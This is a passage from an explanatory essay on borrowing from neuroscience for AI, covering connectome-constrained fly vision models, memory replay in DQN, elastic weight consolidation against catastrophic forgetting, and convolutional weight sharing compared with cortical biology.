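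Gershman also argues that claiming only loose inspiration from the brain says almost nothing if the inspiration is loose enough. Anyone who wants to borrow more specifically, he argues, needs a computational framework to decide which details to take.

This leaves the brain a larger role than it may seem to, as older research shows. In 1956, before Reichardt studied flies, he and the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein proposed an algorithm for detecting motion, based on how beetles turn when they see moving patterns. It compares the signals from two neighbouring light sensors, A and B. A sensor's signal is +1 if the light reaching it has just become brighter, −1 if it has become darker, and 0 if it hasn't changed. The algorithm delays A's signal by one moment and multiplies it by B's current signal. It then does the same with A and B swapped, and subtracts the second product from the first.

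If a bright spot moves from A to B, A's delayed +1 coincides with B's +1, and the output is +1. If the spot moves from B to A, the output is −1. But if the spot turns from bright to dark on its way from A to B, the output is 1 × −1 = −1, so the detector signals the wrong direction. Flies and people make the same mistake, which people experience as an illusion called reverse-phi.

Hassenstein and Reichardt needed mathematics from outside biology to write the algorithm down, as Gershman would expect. But the mathematics didn't single out this arrangement of delays and multiplications, and the beetle's behaviour narrowed the choice considerably. Pillow's examples, grid cells and replay, were also discovered through recordings rather than theory. Gershman argues convincingly that data alone, however plentiful, won't produce an algorithm. Under his argument, researchers can still use data to reject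 candidate algorithms or to learn that they need a new one.

### A wiring diagram and a task

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. Jonas and Kording had a complete equivalent for the chip but could not derive the instruction cycle from it. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) had more success with a fruit fly because they combined the map with a statement of the problem.

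They built a network with 45,669 model neurons of 64 cell types and about 1.5 million connections, all based on the fly's early visual system. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau\,\dot V_i = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \alpha\,\sigma\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j) + e_i,$$

where $\dot V_i$ is the rate at which the voltage changes and $e_i$ is input from the eye. $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$, taken from the connectome. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and comes mostly from data on which chemicals each cell type releases. The function $f$ turns negative voltages into 0.

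The connectome doesn't show how fast a neuron responds ($\tau$), its resting voltage ($V^{\text{rest}}$), or the strength of a single synapse ($\alpha$). Lappalainen and colleagues gave all neurons of one type the same $\tau$ and $V^{\text{rest}}$, and all connections between the same two types the same $\alpha$. That left 65 + 65 + 604 = 734 unknown numbers, with one cell type counted twice because it works in two separate places. A comparable network without the wiring data would have had about three million.

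They found these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in scenes from *Sintel*, an animated film. A small second network produced the estimate from the model neurons' activity, but it received only one instant of that activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether 32 cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction was right for all of them. The networks also correctly predicted that neurons called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion and that the cells that feed them do not.

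They could also examine how the model T4 cells compute the direction of motion. Each cell gets fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and delayed inhibition from one side. An edge that reaches the centre first excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels much of it. This mechanism agrees with recordings from flies. Hassenstein and Reichardt's procedure also computes the direction of motion, but it uses multiplication.

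The controls showed that both the wiring and the task were necessary. Networks with the full connectome but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the light and dark preferences well, but not the direction preferences. Trained networks built using only which cell types connect made poor predictions. Networks built using which individual cells connect, but not the number of synapses between them, predicted that a cell prefers some direction of motion but not which one.

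Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when this approach should work, using artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain, copied its wiring, and trained the copy on the same task. When each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between the copy's activity and the original's was 0.85. With 80% of the connections it was 0.38, because a densely connected network can do a task in many more ways. If the copy also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at any density.

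These results fit Gershman's argument fairly well. Lappalainen and colleagues supplied the computational level by choosing motion as the task, but nobody had to guess the algorithm. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred function from wiring without training a network. He predicted that six other types of fly cell help detect the orientation of lines and edges. He could recognize such a circuit partly because neuroscientists had studied orientation-detecting cells in mammals since the 1950s.

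### Follow-up studies of the fly network

Training doesn't always find the fly's own solution. For one subtype of T4, the 50 networks fell into three groups: one preferred upward motion, as real flies' cells do, one preferred downward motion, and one had no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. A network that always predicts no motion scores 5.77 (Liu, 2026, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*), so the group that matched real flies did only slightly better than the group with the opposite preference. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained such networks and found that good task performance didn't reliably identify the ones that matched real flies.

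*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested all 50 of the original networks. Across the eight subtypes of T4 and T5, only 190 of 400 preferred directions were within 45 degrees of the fly's, where chance would give about 100. Silencing T4 and T5 ruined motion detection in 40 networks, but two still passed the test. In the reverse-phi test, 46 of the 50 networks reversed at one speed, but so did ordinary convolutional networks under some conditions, so this reversal is weak evidence that a network uses the fly's algorithm. Flies also turn in response to certain stationary patterns of light and shade, and none of the 50 networks reproduced this for both versions of the pattern.

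Recording from a few neurons might solve much of this problem. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar copied one network's wiring, but not the properties of its neurons, into another, according to an abstract on the seminar site World Wide. According to a second abstract there (2024), the wiring often did not determine the activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity. Their theory also helps experimenters choose which neurons to record.

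Whether the fly's wiring is good in its own right also matters for transfer. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares the real wiring with randomized versions on tasks such as recognizing shapes, and finds that the real wiring does best among economical designs. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed.

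Liu shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. With all its connections rotated by 180 degrees, the fly network can perform almost as well as the original; its error is only about 0.07 higher. But when Liu ran the rotated network with the parameters trained for the original wiring, its error was 32% higher. Scrambling the layout of the connections, which does real damage, raised the error by only 7%. The test measured how well the wiring matched parameters tuned for a different wiring.

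Some advantages of the real wiring survive fairer tests. In Liu's model of the fly's internal compass, the real wiring held a heading in darkness with 42% of the 400 settings tried, while two thoroughly rewired versions never did. But *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) found that maps of this circuit made by different methods can differ as much as maps of different flies, and a model trained on one map may fail on another.

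### Byrnes on learning algorithms

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that building brain-inspired AI needs far less than a full understanding of the brain. If he is right, AI researchers might be able to borrow from the human brain even though all this work concerns a small part of a fly's brain.

Byrnes accepts that the brain probably does some useful things in ways nobody will ever understand. His example is a small group of neurons in crustaceans whose function is to produce a regular oscillation. The mechanism is horribly complicated, but a programmer can produce a regular oscillation in one line of code. He thinks this holds quite generally. If a circuit is useful, there should be an understandable reason why, and someone who knows the reason can write a program that does the same useful thing.

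He is much more confident about the neocortex, the large outer sheet of a mammal's brain, than about the brainstem and hypothalamus. He regards the neocortex as a fairly uniform learning machine that builds a predictive model and uses it to choose actions. He thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus hold evolved instincts, and an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others may have no neat explanation. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the full design of a 100-neuron worm, because people at least know which human abilities they are trying to explain.

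The argument is most convincing for learning algorithms because, as Poggio noted, an engineer who can train a system doesn't need to understand what it learns. Q-learning can be written as one equation, while a trained DQN has over a million weights and an adult brain holds the details of what it has learned over decades.

The argument is weaker for abilities that come from learning. Recognizing a cat is useful and easy to describe, but nobody managed to write good rules for it by hand, and the networks that now do it are hard to interpret. Byrnes could reply that the understandable part is how the network learned, but that depends on the neocortex having a general learning algorithm simple enough to find, which is a main point of dispute.

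In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, a reader pointed out that he seemed to want Marr's computational and algorithmic levels but not the implementation level, and asked whether psychology, with little neuroscience, might then be enough. Byrnes replied that he combines ideas from every level and hadn't seen a convincing case of someone getting from psychology to an algorithm without considering how the brain is built. The reader offered recent research on how people plan and reason as counterexamples.

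Byrnes also explained that behaviour is hard to interpret by itself because adults' behaviour mostly reflects what they have learned and infants' mostly reflects what is innate, while someone building AI wants to know about the learning algorithm. This seems right, so the most useful experiments are probably those that follow learning as it happens. The reader's classification still fits the program Byrnes wants to write, however much neuroscience it takes to find the algorithm.

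### Evidence for an algorithm

A proposed algorithm has to work when run on realistic inputs. Many wrong candidates will pass this test, but it quickly exposes missing steps.

Mistakes can distinguish rival algorithms, just as they distinguished two descriptions of GPT-4, unless the rivals make the same mistake, as with reverse-phi.

Recordings help support an algorithm when it predicts a quantity that the brain must compute along the way. The prediction should preferably come before anyone has looked for the quantity. But many signals merely accompany a computation, like the brightness preferences on the chip. Wiring is better for ruling algorithms out. If an algorithm needs one cell type to inhibit another and no path connects them, the algorithm is wrong, or at least incomplete.

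Interventions provide the best evidence when the algorithm predicts a specific effect. Learning that a lesion stops a behaviour reveals little, as the chip's transistors showed. Testing a specific prediction is much more informative, such as the prediction that a T4 cell will respond to motion in both directions once its delayed inhibition is removed. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* applies this kind of test to models of the cortex, checking how well they predict what happens when experimenters switch off a brain area with light. The predictions improved when each model neuron could only excite or only inhibit others, and when inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. Several other biological features made no difference or made the predictions worse.

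Sometimes two algorithms both fit all the evidence. A neuroscientist then needs another experiment to choose between them, but an engineer can build both. Multiplying two signals takes only a few lines of code, as does cancelling one with the other, and the better choice for a drone's camera may not be the one that flies use.

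## Worked case: memory replay and protected weights

A neural network that learns a second task often loses the first, whereas a person who learns to drive doesn't forget how to swim. Engineers have two remedies that resemble processes in the brain. Memory replay repeats old experiences during new learning, and weight protection limits changes to the connections that old skills depend on. In both cases, the brain and the machine share the problem and part of the procedure, but their physical parts have almost nothing in common.

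### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a network trains on a new one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes it to training on the new task changing weights that the old task depends on. A single unit with two inputs can show this. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 2. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the output should be 0.

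Suppose that training on task A has left both weights at 1, which gives the right answer. Training on task B then lowers $w_1$ to 0 but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the second input is always 0 in task B. The unit now gets task B right, but its output on task A has fallen from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, but training on task B's examples can't raise $w_2$ to 2.

Alternating between the tasks moves the weights toward values that solve both. Suppose each step changes each weight by half the error times that weight's input. A step on task B lowers $w_1$ from 1 to 0.5. The output on task A is then 1.5, so a step on task A raises both weights by 0.25, to 0.75 and 1.25. After ten rounds, the weights are 0.06 and 1.94. Mixing old examples with new ones is called interleaving, and it only works if the old examples are still available.

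An animal has its experiences one after another and can't repeat them at will. At the computational level, its problem is to end up with connections that suit all its experience so far, although only the latest part is present. A neural network that learns tasks in sequence has the same problem.

### A fast memory and a slow one

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain solves this problem with two memory systems. Much of their evidence comes from damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and the areas around it. In the 1950s, a surgeon removed large parts of these areas, including the hippocampus, from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterward, HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He had also lost memories from the weeks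 and months before the operation, but kept older ones. People with this kind of damage can still learn some skills through practice, such as reading mirror-reversed print.

Experiments on rats gave a similar result. The rats performed at chance if researchers had damaged the hippocampal system within a day of an experience, but did much better if the damage came later.

After hippocampal damage, the rats remembered older experiences better than recent ones, so something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger between the experience and the damage. This rules out a simpler explanation, in which the brain stores a short-lived copy of each memory in the hippocampus and a longer-lived copy elsewhere, and both only fade. Damage would then leave only the longer-lived copy, which would be weaker for older memories.

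McClelland and colleagues called their account complementary learning systems. It describes an algorithm:

1. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly by changing its own synapses.
2. It later reinstates the experience in the neocortex, in between other experiences.
3. Each reinstatement changes the neocortex's synapses slightly.
4. After enough of these changes, the neocortex can recall the memory without the hippocampus.

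In people this process can take 15 years or more, and McClelland and colleagues asked whether the slowness served a purpose. They found one in artificial networks, which discover what many examples have in common only if they learn gradually and from interleaved examples. A neocortex that learned each new fact quickly would damage existing knowledge. The idea that engineers later credited to the brain therefore came partly from the failures of earlier artificial networks. McClelland and colleagues list Marr's 1971 theory as the first of several accounts that share many points with theirs.

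Neuroscientists have recorded this replay in the hippocampus and neocortex during sleep and rest. Etter (2025) says in *The brain as a blueprint* that the exact role of replay remains unknown, and that it also happens while animals are awake. One recent hypothesis is that awake replay adjusts an animal's estimates of future reward, which is close to what DQN does with its stored experience.

### Experience replay in DQN

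DQN's developers trained a separate network for each Atari game, so DQN didn't have to remember one game while learning another. The order of its experiences still caused a problem, which experience replay addresses. The replay buffer holds the latest million frames, or about 18 hours of play. After every four moves, DQN draws 32 stored moments at random and uses them for a Q-learning update.

DQN therefore uses each moment about eight times on average, instead of once. Drawing moments at random also makes each update more reliable. Without a buffer, 32 moments in a row would cover about two seconds of play, and 32 nearly identical screens contain little more information than one. If the update that a single moment suggests has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two moments have correlation $\rho$, the average over $n$ moments has variance

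$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

For 32 unrelated moments, this is about $0.03\,\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, it is $0.90\,\sigma^2$, so averaging barely helps.

Third, replay prevents a feedback loop in which DQN's current estimates determine its moves and therefore the data it learns from next. If it estimates that moving left is best, its new data soon comes mostly from the left side of the screen. Learning from that alone can distort its estimates for the right side, which is catastrophic forgetting within a single game. With replay, DQN also learns from earlier moments on both sides, because a large buffer contains many of them.

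DQN calculates the targets for these updates with its target network, an older copy of the main network. Successive screens look alike, so an update that raises the main network's estimate for one screen often raises its estimate for the next, which would also raise the target if the main network calculated it. Keeping the copy fixed for a while stops the target from moving with every update.

The developers measured the contribution of replay and the target network by ablation, which means removing a part of a system to see how much worse it does. They trained each version for 10 million frames, about a week of play, at three learning rates and kept the best score. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, lists the results:

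| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay helped in every game, and in Breakout it accounted for nearly all the improvement. In Seaquest, the target network alone did better than replay alone. Using both also raised scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. In River Raid, the target network alone added 1,415 points and replay alone added 2,649, but both together added 5,994.

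Brunskill's slides also include a simple linear model, which in some games beat a deep network that had neither replay nor a target network. Brunskill concludes that a deep network alone sometimes hurt performance, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the linear model had both replay and a target network. Even with them, it scored only 3 in Breakout, where the deep network with both scored 317, so replay was not enough by itself.

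The ablation doesn't show why replay helped, because removing the buffer takes away both the reuse of experience and the random order. The developers had also tuned DQN's settings on a few games, including three of these five, which may have favoured the complete system.

Machines can also break up correlations in other ways. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, names PPO as the most popular method in this field as of autumn 2025. PPO usually collects experience from many copies of a game at once, and the screens differ because the copies are at different points in play. It discards this experience after a few updates. An animal can't use this method because it has only one stream of experience.

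### Did the brain inspire replay?

Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of the brain's memory systems "directly inspired" experience replay, and they compared DQN's buffer to "a very primitive hippocampus". Hassabis helped develop DQN, so he was well placed to know why DeepMind took replay seriously. But replay was more than 20 years old by then. Lin tested it in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991), four years before McClelland and colleagues published their theory.

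*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gives a fuller account of replay. The learner was a simulated creature that had to find food while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. Lin justified replay on practical grounds, because ordinary Q-learning used each experience once and then discarded it. This was wasteful when experiences were rare or, like injuries, harmful to repeat.

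Replay also spread credit faster, especially in reverse order. Suppose four moves lead to a reward of 1, all estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. The first pass through the moves in their original order changes only the last estimate, to 1, because each earlier move still leads to a situation worth 0. Credit takes four passes to reach the first move. Replaying the moves backwards takes one pass and gives estimates of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, from the last move to the first. In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that a rat's hippocampus replays a run in reverse just after the rat finishes it. Lin's use of reverse order predates that discovery, so this looks like convergence, in which engineers and evolution arrive independently at a similar solution.

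Lin also recognized that replay can mislead a learner if the rules of its world have changed since it stored the experience. Replaying one experience too often is also harmful. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, a learner that keeps replaying one occasion when it escaped the penalty will conclude that the action is safe.

The 1995 theory can't have inspired Lin's invention, although older ideas about memory might have. Lin's stated reasons are enough to explain it without reference to the brain. "Directly inspired" describes DeepMind's decision to use replay better than it describes the method's origin. Neuroscience may have mattered here in the other way that Hassabis and colleagues describe, by giving researchers a reason to work more on an existing technique. That encouragement could have been valuable because, according to Parr, many people spent the 20 years after TD-Gammon,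 a backgammon program of 1992, trying to combine neural networks with learning from reward in other domains, and they often failed. The wider dispute over credit includes many other methods with more than one plausible source.

### From stable synapses to elastic weights

The history of weight protection is clearer, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues started from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its excitatory synapses get stronger, and the dendritic spines at these synapses (small bumps on the receiving neuron) grow. The enlarged spines last for months, even while the mouse learns other things. When experimenters selectively erased these spines, the mouse lost the skill, which shows that it depends on those synapses.

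The enlarged spines belong to the implementation level. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took from them the algorithmic idea of making a connection harder to change if an old skill depends on it. They called their version elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The mouse experiments don't provide a formula for how much a skill depends on a connection, so the researchers got one from probability theory.

Let $w$ stand for all the weights, and let $A$ and $B$ be the data for an old and a new task. The goal is to find the most probable weights given both sets of data. If the two sets are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

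$$\log p(w \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid A) + \text{constant}.$$

The term $\log p(B \mid w)$ is the negative of the new task's loss, $L_B(w)$. All the information from task A is in $\log p(w \mid A)$, so the network could in principle learn task B without seeing task A's data again.

For a large network, nobody can compute $\log p(w \mid A)$ exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it near $w^*$, the weights after training on task A. Its slope there is about zero, because $w^*$ is roughly the most probable setting. Close to such a peak, a smooth function looks like an upside-down parabola:

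$$\log p(w \mid A) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

Here $F_i$ measures how sharply task A's loss rises as weight $i$ moves away from its old value. It comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. One can estimate it by averaging the squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to that weight, which is cheap even for large networks. Reversing the signs and adding a constant $\lambda$, which sets how much the old task matters, gives the loss that EWC minimizes:

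$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

The second term acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that task A depends on. For a third task, one can add the new penalty to the old one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic.

A small case shows the effect. Suppose two weights are both 0 after task A, with $F = 9$ for the first and $F = 0.1$ for the second. The new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ for each weight, so it would like both to be 2. With $\lambda = 1$, each weight minimizes

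$$\frac{1}{2}(w-2)^2 + \frac{1}{2}Fw^2.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $w - 2 + Fw = 0$, so $w = 2/(1+F)$. The first weight, with $F = 9$, ends at 0.2, and the second, with $F = 0.1$, ends at about 1.82. The table compares these results with those for no protection and for equal springs, whose stiffness is the average of the two $F$ values.

| Method | First weight | Second weight | Increase in old-task loss | New-task loss |
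|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 | 2 | 18.2 | 0 |
| Equal springs | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 2.69 |
| EWC | 0.20 | 1.82 | 0.35 | 1.64 |

EWC does better than equal springs on both tasks, because it lets the second weight move almost freely.

Separate springs can't represent how a change in one weight can make up for a change in another. In the earlier example of a unit with two inputs, both weights were 1 after task A, and task A's output was equally sensitive to each. With $F = 1$ for both weights and $\lambda = 1$, EWC ends at 0.5 and 1. The output is then 1.5 on task A, where it should be 2, and 0.5 on task B, where it should be 0. EWC misses the perfect solution, 0 and 2, because it penalizes any change in either weight, even when the two changes cancel out on task A. The full Fisher matrix would include the missing information, but for a network with a million weights it has a trillion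 entries.

### How well EWC works

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose a new way to shuffle the pixels and applied it to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network forgot each task as it learned the next. Pulling every weight toward its old value with equal strength preserved the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

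They also checked whether the network used the same weights for different tasks. When two tasks differed only in a shuffled patch of 8 by 8 pixels, the network used similar weights for both throughout its layers. When the patch measured 26 by 26, it used different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, where both tasks needed the same labels for the ten digits.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication of the earlier paper of the same title, added tasks with rotated digits. It also found that networks trained with EWC forgot much less but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

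The Atari test was harder. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten games in a random order, sometimes returning to earlier games. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, but it didn't reach the combined score of ten separate DQNs.

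Besides EWC, the system in this experiment relied on a module that recognised which game was on the screen, a few weights specific to each game, and a separate replay buffer for each game. It used replay to learn over short periods and EWC to remember over long ones.

To see why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single game. The noise did less harm when they concentrated it on weights with a low $F$, so $F$ measures importance. But it still did harm when they confined it to changes that should have had no effect according to $F$. EWC therefore leaves unprotected some weights that the old game needs.

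EWC is weaker still when each task introduces new categories. A network might learn to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on, and finally have to choose among all ten digits. It has never been trained to tell a 1 from a 7, and protecting its weights can't make up for that. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias tested this case in 2019. EWC's accuracy was about 20%, which a network can achieve by remembering only the last two digits, while replaying generated images of earlier digits gave about 90%.

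### Language models in 2025 and 2026

A language model has the same problem whenever a company trains it on new text. Replay has become a common solution, although Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data grows with each one. Text turned out to need little storage. The 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5 would take up 72 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a few hard disks.

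Developers can replay just part of the old text. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2024 that a mixture with 5% old text was enough when a model moved from one English collection to another. When they also adjusted the size of the updates over time, the model did about as well as one retrained on everything. For a larger change, from English to German, they used 25% old text.

EWC is harder to use at this scale. It needs two extra numbers for each weight, the old value and $F$. If each number takes two bytes, a model with 7 billion weights needs 28 gigabytes on top of the original 14. Computing $F$ also requires the old data, which outsiders often can't get, even for models whose weights are public.

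Researchers still use the more general idea of protecting what old skills depend on. In October 2025, a team at Meta led by Jessy Lin gave a language model a large bank of memory slots. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots it used unusually often on the new text compared with ordinary text. Its score on a test of general questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The Meta method measures importance by how often the model uses a slot, whereas EWC uses the slope of the loss.

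Google researchers presented another approach, Nested Learning, in November 2025. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Their test system, Hope, has a series of memory blocks that update at different intervals. Over a million tokens, one block might update 1,000 times and another only ten. The slow blocks can retain what the fast ones overwrite. This resembles the fast hippocampus and slow neocortex, but with a range of speeds instead of just two. Google reported that Hope predicted text better than standard transformers of the same size. But better prediction doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting, and the models compared had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems.

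Etter's survey, from the same month, still calls forgetting a significant challenge for current networks. It also describes a form of replay closer to the brain's, in which a network regenerates its own internal activity instead of storing or recreating the original inputs.

### What engineers left out

Both methods work without most of the biology that surrounds them in the brain:

| Method | In the brain | In the machine |
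|---|---|---|
| Replay | Happens largely during sleep and rest | Happens every few moves during play |
| Replay | Reinstates patterns of neural activity | Reads back exact copies of old screens |
| Replay | Often runs through events in order | Draws single moments at random |
| Replay | Depends on a separate structure with its own synapses | Depends on a list in ordinary memory |
| Weight protection | Enlarges dendritic spines | Stores two extra numbers per weight |
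| Weight protection | Takes place at individual synapses | Follows a calculation over the whole network after each task |

None of these omissions appears to do any harm, although nobody has tested them all one by one. Leaving out the original order helps DQN because successive moments are very similar.

One omission did affect how well DQN played. The hippocampus seems to replay rewarding events more often than others, while DQN is equally likely to replay any stored moment. When Tom Schaul and colleagues later made DQN replay some moments more often than others, it played better. Hassabis and colleagues present this as a parallel with the brain's preference for reward. The parallel is loose, because Schaul's method favours the moments where DQN's prediction was most wrong, which include unexpected losses as well as unexpected rewards.

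## Third step: decide which biological details to keep

Replay and weight protection work in machines even though engineers left out almost all of the biology around them. Other ideas are more likely to fail when details are left out, and we can't tell from a description of a neuron which of its features a machine will need. Researchers can test a detail by dropping or contradicting it in a machine and seeing whether the machine still does its job, by removing it from a faithful model of brain tissue, or by adding it to a network that already works. These tests answer different questions. For example, removing a detail from a model neuron shows what that detail does for the neuron, which may be of no use to a machine.

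### Contradicting the biology: convolution

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field where light affects it. In what they called simple cells, light in one part of the receptive field excited the cell and light in the part beside it inhibited the cell. A simple cell therefore responds best to a bar or edge at a particular place and angle. Complex cells, which they described in 1962, also respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle, but they keep responding when it shifts slightly.

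Kunihiko Fukushima used both kinds of cell in the neocognitron, a pattern-recognition network he published in 1980. Layers of feature detectors, modelled on simple cells, alternated with layers of units modelled on complex cells, which responded if a feature appeared anywhere within a small region. All the detectors for one feature had the same weights but covered different parts of the image. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of this kind with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. Because its detectors shared weights, the network had only 9,760 separate parameters for its 64,660 connections.

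Using the same weights at every position is called convolution. In one dimension, a unit at position $i$ that receives inputs $x_j$ normally computes

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j,$$

with a separate weight for every pair of positions. A convolutional unit computes

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j,$$

so the weight depends only on how far apart the two positions are.

Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel did not find identical copies. In their 1959 study, receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in shape. Thirty-six of 45 cells responded to only one eye. In 1974 they reported that receptive fields get larger with distance from the centre of gaze.

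A convolutional layer contains many different filters, so the variety alone doesn't quite contradict convolution. But convolution also assumes that the same set of filters is present everywhere in the image, which is false if receptive fields get larger with distance from the centre of gaze.

The assumption saves a great many weights. Take a small greyscale image with 1,024 positions (32 by 32) and a layer with 16 filters, each 5 by 5:

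| Wiring | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 16 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 16,777,216 |
| Every unit sees a 5-by-5 patch, with its own weights | 16 × 1,024 × 25 = 409,600 |
| Every unit sees a 5-by-5 patch, with shared weights | 16 × 25 = 400 |

Local wiring, which resembles the biology, cuts the number of weights by a factor of 41, and sharing weights across positions, which contradicts the biology, cuts it by another factor of 1,024. Sharing works because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, so a filter learned in one place is useful everywhere else. This regularity is a property of images, so it belongs to the computational level.

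*Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2021) compares convolutional networks with networks that keep the local wiring but give every position its own weights instead of sharing them across positions. On ImageNet, a convolutional network labelled 63.5% of photographs correctly and the unshared version 46.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showing the unshared network 16 shifted copies of each image raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 85.0%, still short of the convolutional network's 88.3%.

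### How a brain might do without shared weights

A synapse can't copy the strength of another synapse across the cortex, so a brain needs some other way to get the benefit of sharing. Pogodin and colleagues proposed a sleep-like phase. While the network learns from images, the weights at different positions drift apart. During the sleep phase, sideways connections within a layer make groups of neurons fire together, so that all the neurons they feed receive the same input pattern $\mathbf{x}$. Each of those neurons then adjusts its weights by

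$$\Delta \mathbf{w}_i \propto -(z_i - \bar z)\,\mathbf{x} - \gamma\,(\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{init}}),$$

where $z_i$ is its response, $\bar z$ is the group's average response, and $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{init}}$ holds its weights at the start of the phase. The first term pulls each neuron's response toward the average. The second, which is weak, stops the neurons from forgetting what they learned while awake.

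Suppose two neurons each have a single weight, 0.4 and 0.8, and both receive an input of 1. Their average response is 0.6. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the weights settle at about 0.58 and 0.62, which is nearly the same as sharing one weight.

The locally connected network reached 59.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a sleep phase after every 2,560 images, and 54.5% with one after every 25,600. Each figure comes from a single training run, and to save time Pogodin and colleagues set the weights directly to their average instead of simulating the full sleep phase. The scheme also needs very precise sideways wiring, and the networks still learned by backpropagation between sleep phases. The results show only that something close to convolution is possible in a brain.

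An engineer doesn't need the sleep phase, because a computer can store one copy of the weights. Later networks are evidence for keeping the shared weights. Vision transformers, which match convolutional networks when they have enough training data, drop most of the local wiring by letting every patch of an image influence every other patch, but they still apply the same weights to every patch. Local wiring, the part of convolution with the best biological support, has therefore turned out to be easier to give up than weight sharing, which contradicts the biology.

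### Removing a detail from a model neuron

Real neurons are more complicated than the units in most deep networks, partly because of NMDA receptors, a type of channel at excitatory synapses. These channels pass little current unless neurotransmitter has arrived and the voltage around them is already raised, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours are active.

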